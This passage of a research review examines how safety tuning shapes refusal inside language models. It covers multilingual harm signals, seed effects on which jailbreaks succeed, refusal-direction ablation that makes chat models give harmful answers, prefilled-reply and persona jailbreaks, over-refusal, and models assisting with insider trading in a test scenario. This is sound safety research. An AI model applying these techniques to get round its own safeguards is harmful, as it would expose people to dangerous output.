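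They measured the harm signal with linear probes, scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, including the middle languages where the models often complied, so in those languages the harm signal was present but the refusal signal was too weak. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5 in the late layers, which suggests that the harm signal had collapsed.

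The geometry fits this account. In high-resource languages, the activation patterns that separate harmful from harmless prompts were at angles of 40° to 65° to the English ones. In the lowest-resource languages, the angle was close to 90°, at which two patterns have nothing in common. But the relationship between the harm and refusal signals differed among the three models. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya, and with a stronger one in Qwen. These measurements are also only correlational, because Ifebi and colleagues did not alter the activations.

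Aziz and colleagues did alter them. They built a harm signal from the ten high-resource languages and found that removing it made refusals rare in those languages, so it also acted as a refusal signal. The signal still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85, but harmful prompts scored lower on it than in the high-resource languages. As a made-up example of why that matters, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, harmless prompts average 0 and the model refuses above 2.

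| Average score of harmful prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (high-resource) | 0.98 | 84% | 2% |
| 1.5 (low-resource) | 0.86 | 31% | 2% |

In the second row, a probe can still tell the two kinds of prompt apart fairly well, but the model answers most of the harmful prompts.

If the threshold is the problem, resetting it for each language should help. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the high-resource activations and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They then strengthened the signal on prompts the classifier flagged and removed it from the rest, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. Weak signals do not explain every failure, however.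 In about two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the model did not refuse even though the classifier had flagged the prompt and the signal had been strengthened.

Aziz and colleagues found the harm signal intact in the lowest-resource languages, whereas *Minionese* found that it collapsed. One possible reason is that *Minionese* pairs each harmful prompt with a close harmless match, and these are harder to tell apart than prompts from two unrelated collections. Another is that Aziz and colleagues read the signal in middle layers, while the collapse in *Minionese* was clearest in late ones.

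Much of what a model learns about harm carries over to languages with few safety examples, but often too weakly to produce a refusal. Neither study changed the safety data, so it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from missing safety examples and how much from the model understanding the language poorly.

### Identical data, different failures

If coverage decided which jailbreaks work, two models trained on the same data should fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using one-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a public collection. The collection includes 25 data recipes, each a pretraining data set with its own sources and filtering. Each recipe has three models that differ in their pretraining seed, which sets the random initial weights and the order of the data.

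Chang and colleagues safety-tuned all 75 base models the same way, with supervised tuning followed by DPO. They tuned each model twice, using different post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 tuned models. Each tuned model replied 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automatic judge marked the refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt was the share of its replies that did not refuse.

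The researchers then correlated these rates for each pair of models. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of a rate, and this noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. They corrected for it with

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

where r_ab is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρ is a model's reliability, estimated by comparing one half of its replies with the other. For one typical pair, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

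| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety tuning in a different order changed almost nothing. Repeating the pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three changes ranked the same way in all 25 recipes.

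Even the seed does not determine the outcome. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, so the initial weights and data order were identical. But parallel calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable, and in a short test the weights differed after the first step. After tuning, models from runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844, which is far closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds than to the 0.985 for copies of one run.

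Part of the difference between runs comes from the refusal signal. In 12 pairs of models from different runs, the researchers adjusted one model's refusal signal on each prompt to match its strength in the other model. This closed about half (0.492) of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for copies of one run. When they matched the strengths to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike. So pretraining runs on the same data can produce one model with a strong refusal signal on a prompt and another with a weak one, and that difference changes which jailbreaks work.

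How often a model fails is separate from which prompts it fails on. The pretraining data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in models' average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The data recipe's share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. Under a second judge, it fell to 23%, while the run's share was 49%. For over-refusal of benign prompts, the run accounted for 72% of the variance and the data recipe for 12%.

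The main judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 0.528, but the researchers' audit lowered this to 0.278. Such errors could exaggerate the similarity between near-identical models, so the researchers also labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. Copies of the same run were still more similar to each other than different runs were, by 0.156 on the human labels and 0.203 on the judge's.

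The result is less certain to hold for the models people use. The gap between copies and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, but these figures are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. All the models also went through the same tuning pipeline, which didn't include reinforcement learning. They failed on many prompts, and runs would have less room to differ if the models refused nearly every jailbreak.

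### Changing the safety data

The 25 recipes varied the pretraining data, but mismatched generalisation is about how the safety data compares with the pretraining data. Chang and colleagues therefore replaced the 110,800 safety examples used in supervised tuning with the same number from other public collections, keeping the number of refusals to harmful prompts at 52,123. The gap between copies and separate runs barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178, so the effect of the run does not depend on one particular set of safety examples.

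The safety data still seems to matter. When two models came from the same pretraining run but had different safety data, their failure rates correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues therefore limit their main conclusion to models with the same post-training.

The most direct evidence on coverage is a breakdown by prompt type, which the researchers added after seeing the results. Nearly half the original safety examples came from the training split of WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and the replacement removed them. The test prompts came from a separate part of WildJailbreak and from HarmBench, which uses jailbreaks written by people.

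| What changed | Correlation on WildJailbreak prompts | Correlation on HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Pretraining run only | 0.854 | 0.773 |

For the type of jailbreak that the original safety data covered, changing that data altered the pattern of failures far more than a new run did. For the other type, it altered the pattern slightly less than a new run did. What the safety examples cover therefore affects which prompts fail.

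The researchers expected more failures without the WildJailbreak examples, but the average failure rate measured by the judge fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The two data sets also differed in other ways. For example, only the old one included refusals of benign prompts (10,087) and harmful replies (225). Training on examples of one type of jailbreak can change how a model handles that type without making the model safer overall.

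### Prompts that have become too familiar

A forum report from 2026 raises the possibility that familiarity can even make a prompt more dangerous. The researchers took a widely published test scenario about insider trading, wrote 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each version 100 times on several models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3 assisted with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs on the published wording but about 1% on shorter versions. Qwen 3 assisted in 0% of runs on much shorter versions and about 30% on slightly shorter ones.

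The report suggests that the scenario entered the newer models' training data and left a blind spot around its published form. If so, more coverage would have made the models less safe in that scenario. For instance, a model might learn the misconduct from published accounts of the test instead of learning to refuse it.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers studied only one scenario and did not show that it was in any model's training data. The scenario was written to put pressure on a model, so a shorter version may work less well because it leaves out some of that pressure. Qwen also failed on rewordings of similar length, which suggests an effect of length or detail as much as memory of the exact wording. A better test would compare published scenarios with equally demanding unpublished ones, in models trained before and after publication.

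### How much is left to chance?

The correlations from Chang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in failures the models share. If each model's pattern of failures is the sum of independent parts, and all the models vary equally across prompts, then the correlation between two models is the share of that variation that comes from the parts they have in common.

| Source of variation in which prompts fail | Approximate share |
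|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 78% |
| Pretraining data | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 17% |
| Order of examples in safety tuning | 2% |

All of these models share most of the pattern, and most of the differences between them come from the training run. Coverage may explain much of the shared part, because all 150 models had the same safety data. But the shared part also includes anything else that makes a prompt easy or hard to refuse, such as how openly it states the harm. The 17% cannot be predicted from either the pretraining data or the safety data.

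Chance matters more for particular combinations of jailbreak and request. Each of the HarmBench prompts combined one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. Chang and colleagues subtracted each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty, leaving only the effect of the combination. This effect correlated at 0.946 between copies of one run but at 0.421 between separate runs on the same data.

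A developer who finds that a model rarely refuses in Swahili therefore has good reason to add safety examples in Swahili, because weak refusal across a whole language is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A list of jailbreaks that worked on one model is less useful for predicting what will work on the next. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after the researchers repeated the safety tuning, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

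## How does a tuned model tell a harmful request from an ordinary one?

Whether a request is harmful often depends on how its parts combine. A model should refuse to design a bomb, but it can design a bicycle or explain the history of bombs, so neither "design" nor "bomb" alone makes a request harmful. Jain and colleagues use examples like these to motivate a controlled study of what safety tuning changes inside a model. They trained small models on an artificial language, which let them decide which combinations were unsafe and which the safety data covered. They also had a copy of each model from just before safety tuning, which companies rarely release.

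### An artificial language with unsafe combinations

An input in this language consists of two task symbols and a text of 15 to 25 symbols. Each task uses a fixed table to replace every symbol in the text with another, and the model has to write out the text after both replacements. A random grammar generates the text. Jain and colleagues split part of this grammar into two halves, one representing harmless subjects and the other dangerous ones.

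Of the ten tasks in the safety data, two are always safe and two are always unsafe. The other six are safe with text from one half of the grammar and unsafe with text from the other half, so for these the model has to consider the task and the text together. To refuse, it writes a "null" symbol at every output position.

Jain and colleagues safety-tuned models with six layers and about three million parameters, using supervised tuning, DPO, and a form of unlearning that trains the model towards the refusal and away from the unsafe answer. With each method, the models scored above 98% both at answering safe inputs and at refusing unsafe ones.

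### What tuning changes inside the model

After safety tuning, the activations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Jain and colleagues measured this by comparing an input's activations a(x) with the average for unsafe inputs, μ_U, and the average for safe inputs, μ_S:

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_U\| - \|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

The vertical bars stand for length, so τ is positive when the input is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning pushed them further apart than supervised tuning did. Tuning also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. In a DPO-tuned model, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones.

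To find out where the clusters come from, Jain and colleagues examined the weights. A layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a weight matrix W. Tuning changes W to W + ΔW, which adds ΔWa to the original output Wa. This added term was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. It was also nearly perpendicular to every output the original weights could produce. Tuning therefore adds a new component to the activations of unsafe inputs and barely changes those of safe inputs.

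The near-orthogonality is less surprising than it sounds because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768. The original weights can reach at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, so even a random change would fall mostly outside them. A more informative comparison is with a model that Jain and colleagues tuned further on instructions without any refusals. Its weight change overlapped more with the original weights, which suggests that learning to refuse has a distinctive effect.

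They also tested the weight change ΔW directly by adding different amounts of it to the original weights W, using W + αΔW. As α rose from 0 to 1, the clusters moved apart. Raising α above 1 made the supervised-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe inputs, but it brought no such gain for the models tuned with DPO or unlearning.

Finally, safety tuning made the models less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. The measure was the local Lipschitz constant, which is the size of the gradient of the model's top output score f with respect to the input:

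$$\text{Lip}(x) = \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2$$

A low value means that a small change to the input barely changes the score. We would expect this if the right output for every unsafe input is the same null symbol. Chat models similarly begin their refusals with a few stock phrases, but Jain and colleagues did not repeat this measurement on a chat model.

They did repeat some of the others, using simple English requests that paired a task with a subject.

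| Finding | Small models | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight change is nearly orthogonal to old weights | Yes | Yes, with a stand-in | No test |
| Weight change acts mainly on unsafe inputs | Yes | Indirect evidence | No test |
| Output is less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs | Yes | No test | No test |

The base version of Llama-2 did not show the clusters, so they came from later training. But Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning and no safety tuning. Jain and colleagues used the base model instead, so their weight change for Llama-2 includes everything the model learned about following instructions. Activations for unsafe requests differed more between the base and chat models than activations for safe requests did, which is indirect evidence that safety tuning contributed to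 the clusters.

### Jailbreaks in the artificial language

Jain and colleagues used the same language to model both hypotheses from 2023. For competing objectives, they built inputs that were partly safe and partly unsafe, either by pairing a safe task with an unsafe one or by mixing text from both halves of the grammar. For mismatched generalisation, they used two task symbols that were absent from the safety data. Each stood for the same task as a symbol in that data, much as words in two languages can have the same meaning.

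The table shows how accurately the models carried out the instructions after tuning at the higher of two learning rates.

| Input | Supervised tuning | DPO | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unsafe input | 51.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Safe task with unsafe task | 88.1% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Text from both halves | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Task symbol missing from safety data | 100% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

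In the top row, the DPO model scored 11.8% at following ordinary unsafe instructions but also 99.6% at writing null symbols for them, and these cannot both be shares of the same outputs. The instruction score may come from giving the model the correct earlier symbols at each step. If so, it partly measures how readily the model continues an answer that has already begun.

With DPO, the success rates for the two kinds of conflicting input were 31.5% and 97.2%, so knowing that a jailbreak involves competing objectives is little help in predicting how well it will work. The experiment also does not separate the two hypotheses cleanly. In the safety data, the tasks in an input were either both safe or both unsafe, and the text came from one half of the grammar. The mixed inputs were therefore also unlike anything in the safety training, and could have succeeded for that reason. They also lacked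 anything like the instructions about the form of a reply that Wei and colleagues used to make refusing difficult.

Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreak inputs produced activations similar to those of safe inputs. Stronger attacks produced a closer resemblance, and the weight change ΔW had almost no effect on the strongest attacks. The new component that normally leads to a refusal was missing. Some resemblance is unavoidable, because any input that the model answers must at some point produce activations in the later layers similar to those of other inputs it answers. Real jailbreaks may also affect harm and refusal differently, which experiments on these small models could not show.

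### The refusal direction

In chat models, the best-known internal difference between harmful and harmless requests is a single direction in the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported it in 2024 for 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers calculated the difference between two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

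Here h(x) stands for the activations for prompt x at one layer and one token position. Each set D contained 128 prompts. The researchers computed a candidate for r at every layer for each template token that follows the user's request. They kept the candidate that was best at causing refusals when they added it and preventing them when they removed it, with little effect on other behaviour.

Adding the direction means replacing h with h + r at one layer. Removing it means subtracting the part of h that lies along the direction, at every layer:

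$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. As an invented example with two-number activations, suppose harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r to the harmless average gives (5, 2), the same as the harmful average. Removing the direction from either average gives (0, 2), after which the two are identical.

Without intervention, the chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the researchers removed the direction, the models refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, but scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models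 repeat common falsehoods. This may be because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse.

Removing the direction did not always stop a model from refusing. With the direction removed and no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests. With its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, it did so for only 22.6%. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. Written safety guidelines can therefore still have an effect after the direction is removed, at least in Llama-2.

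The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, but the researchers acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The models normally refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages contains everything that distinguishes both the requests and the expected replies. The clusters in the artificial language are ambiguous in the same way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formula but groups prompts by whether the model refused them. This grouping fits the name better, although the two groupings overlap heavily in a model that usually refuses what it should.

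### One direction or several?

A difference of averages always produces exactly one direction, so it can't show whether there are others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for other directions that make refusals steadily more likely when added and make the model answer harmful requests when removed. A KL penalty discouraged directions whose removal changed replies to harmless prompts. Removing the directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores less than removing the difference-of-averages direction. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored 55.8 normally, 47.8 without the difference-of-averages direction and 51.4 without the new one.

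They then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. These regions are cones, which contain every combination of some basic directions b with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

Every tested model from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

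Several directions could still belong to one mechanism. If two directions are orthogonal, removing one doesn't change how far the activations extend along the other at that layer. But later layers combine their inputs non-linearly, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened an orthogonal one later in the network. They therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the other equally strong at every layer, and found several directions that passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the original direction.

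These results show that a single direction is too simple an explanation, but they do not establish how many mechanisms a model normally uses. Wollschläger and colleagues produced the target replies for their search by adding or removing the original direction, and they acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited how different the new directions could be. Such a search can also find directions that affect the output but play little part in how the model processes ordinary prompts. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that changes to the text of a prompt can weaken one of the independent directions.

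*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals, refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and refusals of requests that were too vague. The directions differed between categories, although those for safety and content policy were more alike. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper proposes that a shared core controls whether the model refuses, while additional features for each category shape how it refuses. If this is right, a single direction can control refusal well even though refusal has a more complicated structure.

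### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, at the end of the template tokens.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, researchers needed cases where the model made mistakes, either answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. They first found the clusters formed by harmful prompts the model refused and harmless prompts it answered, then checked where the mistakes fell relative to those clusters. They used only plain prompts.

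| Mistake | Nearest cluster at the end of the request | Nearest cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless prompt, refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the request, prompts tended to group by whether they were harmful, but by the end of the full prompt they grouped by how the model was about to respond. So a model can correctly represent whether a request is harmful and still give the wrong reply. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the end of the prompt, which fits the finding that safety tuning has its largest effect there.

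Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, the researchers added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

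In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that this test counts "No" as a refusal, although a model that fully refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by making words of refusal more likely. If so, the "No" could come from a preference for negative words and would reveal little about the model's judgement of harm. The result for the harm direction is more convincing, because a signal that only produced refusals would not make the model say "Certainly".

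According to the same post, harm directions also vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This is compatible with the shared core in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, since many kinds of harm could lead to the same refusal.

The signals for harm and refusal also look more separate in some layers than in others. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, calculated a direction for each signal in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, becoming nearly orthogonal by layer 27. *HARC* reports the same general structure in five model families. Researchers could therefore find a single signal at layer 12 but would find two at layer 27.

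A more basic problem with reading harm from a single token is that the activations there also reflect which token it is. Chang and colleagues calculated a harm direction at the end of the request in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained the scores along that direction. If the harmful requests in a collection tend to end differently from the harmless ones, for instance in punctuation, a direction that mostly detects endings will look like a harm signal.

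When Chang and colleagues compared only requests with the same ending, the harm scores of models trained on the same data still had an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 data recipes, so some signal remained without the effect of endings. These models had one billion parameters, and the effect of endings is a reason to check larger models rather than evidence that their harm signals are spurious. Differences in endings also don't easily explain why adding Zhao and colleagues' harm direction changes answers to a question about harm.

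### Where wrongly refused prompts lie

If a general refusal signal caused all refusals, wrongly refused benign prompts should look much like refused harmful ones just before the reply. Maskey, Dras and Naseem tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026). They gave it ordinary tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a violent sentence or judging its sentiment, and counted any refusal of these tasks as an over-refusal, even if the content itself was harmful.

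Maskey and colleagues found that prompts clustered by task at layer 12. The wrongly refused prompts were spread among the answered prompts for the same task, away from the refused harmful prompts. They measured the clustering with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. The score was 0.45 for prompts grouped by task, but only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task.

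This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues, who found that wrongly refused prompts lay near refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. The choice of layer could explain part of the difference, since Maskey and colleagues found that the distinction between refused and answered prompts peaked in later layers than the distinction between tasks. They also used fixed wording for each task, which makes task differences large. Suppose two tasks lie 10 units apart, while refused and answered prompts for the same task lie 1 unit apart. A wrongly refused translation request would still be closest to other translation requests, but later layers could use the small difference to produce a refusal.

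The direction of that shift differed between tasks and only partly matched the general refusal direction. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the general one. Removing the general direction reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 68% to 20% and did not make the model refuse harmless prompts it had previously answered. Maskey and colleagues also tried adjusting the activations separately for each task.

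| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Benign tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| Removing the general refusal direction | 20% | 25% |
| Adjusting activations for each task | 30% | 0% |

Removing the general direction more than halved over-refusal but reduced correct refusals even more. The task-specific method eliminated over-refusal in this test but also eliminated more than half of the correct refusals, so neither method would be a safe fix by itself. The samples were also small. All 48 over-refusals in the main data set came from sentiment analysis and translation, so they are limited evidence of how over-refusal varies between tasks. Task clusters of similar strength did appear in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

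Over-refusal may therefore involve a smaller change in the model's processing than mistaking the request for a harmful one would. The model processes the refused request as a translation, much as it does the translations it completes, but something in the sensitive wording is enough to change the reply. This could also explain why Xue and colleagues reduced over-refusal so much with benign examples that matched the harmless parts of harmful requests.

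### What can probes and interventions establish?

A linear probe can detect a difference between two groups of prompts without identifying what the difference is. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to separate benign prompts that a model had wrongly refused from harmful prompts it had refused, and the probe was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. They point out that the two groups came from different sources and used different words, so the probe may have learned only those differences. Using harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched wording reduces this problem. Even then, the model may not act on what the probe detects, as Ifebi and colleagues found in some languages.

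Removing a direction can show that refusals depend on it under the tested conditions, and adding it can show that the addition is enough to cause them. Neither test shows what the direction represents, because adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction leads to refusals. A large addition can also push activations to values that no real prompt would produce. Removing a direction can alter other signals in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found.

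Researchers can avoid artificial values by copying activations from one real prompt to another. Maskey and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, from an answered prompt to a refused one. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, and none of the 15 heads they tried reversed any of 10 correct refusals. This suggests that refusal depends on many components together, but testing heads one at a time cannot show which combination matters.

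A signal that detects harmful requests well can work poorly for controlling the model's refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the start of the model's reply. A harm probe caught every attack in the test with no false alarms. When the researchers added the harm direction at every token position, the best setting restored refusals on 83% of harmful prompts but also made the model refuse 40% of benign ones. Changing activations only at the reply's tokens largely avoided refusals of benign prompts. The effect of adding a direction can therefore depend on where researchers add it, and a failed attempt to control a model with a signal does not show that the probe was inaccurate.

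## Does a jailbreak hide the harm or block the refusal?

A jailbroken model may fail to register the harm in a request, or it may register the harm and answer anyway. Replies alone can't show which happened. But the harm and refusal signals inside the model can vary separately, so researchers can measure both on a jailbreak prompt and compare them with the signals for the same request asked plainly.

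| | If the jailbreak hides the harm | If the jailbreak blocks the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal before the reply | Low | High |
| Refusal signal before the reply | Low, because nothing triggers it | Low, or high but overridden |
| During the reply | Harm signal may rise as the model writes harmful text | Harm signal stays high but does not lead to a refusal |

Measuring the harm signal before the model replies is the best way to tell whether a jailbreak hides the harm or blocks the refusal. Once the model has begun writing harmful text, the signal may be high in either case.

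### Lower harm signals in successful jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested four chat models with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. To find a harm direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions at the end of the instruction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had a much weaker harm signal there than plain harmful requests did. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

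Jailbreaks do not seem to work only by hiding harm. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks that buried the request among unrelated writing tasks lowered the harm signal most but did not have the highest success rates. One persona jailbreak lowered it relatively little in Qwen1.5 14B, yet got harmful answers to 96.9% of the prompts.

Ball and colleagues' measurements may also have mixed harm with refusal. They measured at the end of the instruction, which was a template token after the request, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Some of the measured drop in harm could therefore be a drop in refusal. Ball and colleagues knew of this risk and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The harm signal still fell, but by less in every model except MPT 7B.

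A more recent study, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), compared jailbreaks that succeeded with ones that failed. The researchers trained a classifier to give prompts a harm score based on the model's attention patterns. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 harmful requests, both plainly and inside jailbreak text. The jailbreaks raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27. The 27 successful jailbreak prompts tended to have lower harm scores than the 73 that failed, with an AUC of 0.220, where guessing would give 0.5.

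We would expect this if hidden harm helps a jailbreak succeed. But the fall in a request's score from its plain version to its jailbreak version predicted success much less well, with an AUC of 0.421, close to chance. Even among the plain requests, the five that Llama answered tended to have low scores. Some requests may be easier to jailbreak because they look less harmful to the model from the start. The harm score may also partly measure refusal, since a score based on the probabilities of refusal tokens ranked the jailbreaks in the same reversed order.

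A harm detector can separate harmful from benign prompts well and still be poor at stopping the jailbreaks that would succeed. When Luo and colleagues set a filter to block about 5% of benign prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the jailbreaks that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded.

### When the reply has already started

Some jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and supply the first words of a compliant reply, which the model then continues. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* measured harm and refusal under this attack in small open-weight models and one 14-billion-parameter model. It used a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

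| Model | Refused when asked plainly | Refused after a supplied opening | Harm score of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

In the smaller models, refusal no longer distinguished harmful from benign prompts better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B was somewhat more resistant, but its refusal rate still fell from 98% to 24%.

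A transformer computes its activations at each token from that token and earlier ones only, so an attack that adds words to the reply cannot change the harm signal in the prompt. The experiment also showed that the prompts the models answered under the attack had harm scores as high as those of the prompts they refused when asked plainly, so a failure to recognise harm cannot explain the answers.

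The harm signal still had some influence when the supplied opening was weaker. Qwen2.5-1.5B then refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered the other 29, and prompts with higher harm scores were more likely to be refused (AUC 0.63 to 0.72). Prompt length and the number of alarming words did not predict refusal. This fits competing influences that add up in log-odds.

The study also found that the attack works early in the reply. Adding the harm direction during the first half of a short reply, including the supplied opening, restored refusals on 42% of harmful prompts. Adding it throughout restored 41%, while adding it only in the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. A second experiment used the average difference in activations between a model that refuses and one that continues the supplied opening. Adding this difference early in the reply raised refusals to 74% on new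 harmful prompts, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same size. Refusals of benign prompts rose only from 12% to 18%.

To find out why the model continues the harmful answer, the researcher stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the same amount of attention was removed from other tokens. In a base model, which had no safety tuning for an attack to suppress, the same change reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Safety tuning mainly affects what the model does once the opening has less influence, since the tuned model moved toward refusal words and the base model hardly did.

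### Different jailbreaks, different signals

Most jailbreaks change the prompt itself, so how they affect the harm signal is an open question. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of successful jailbreak. One gives the model a persona, one has another language model rewrite the request, and one disguises the request as code. The table gives the results for layer 27, where the harm and refusal directions are almost orthogonal.

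| Prompt | Harm before reply | Refusal before reply | Both signals during reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High | High |
| Benign | Low | Low | Low |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten request | Low | High | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona jailbreak blocked the refusal, and the code jailbreak hid the harm. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns. Ball and colleagues may therefore have found no link between the size of the harm reduction and the success rate because they were comparing jailbreaks that work in different ways.

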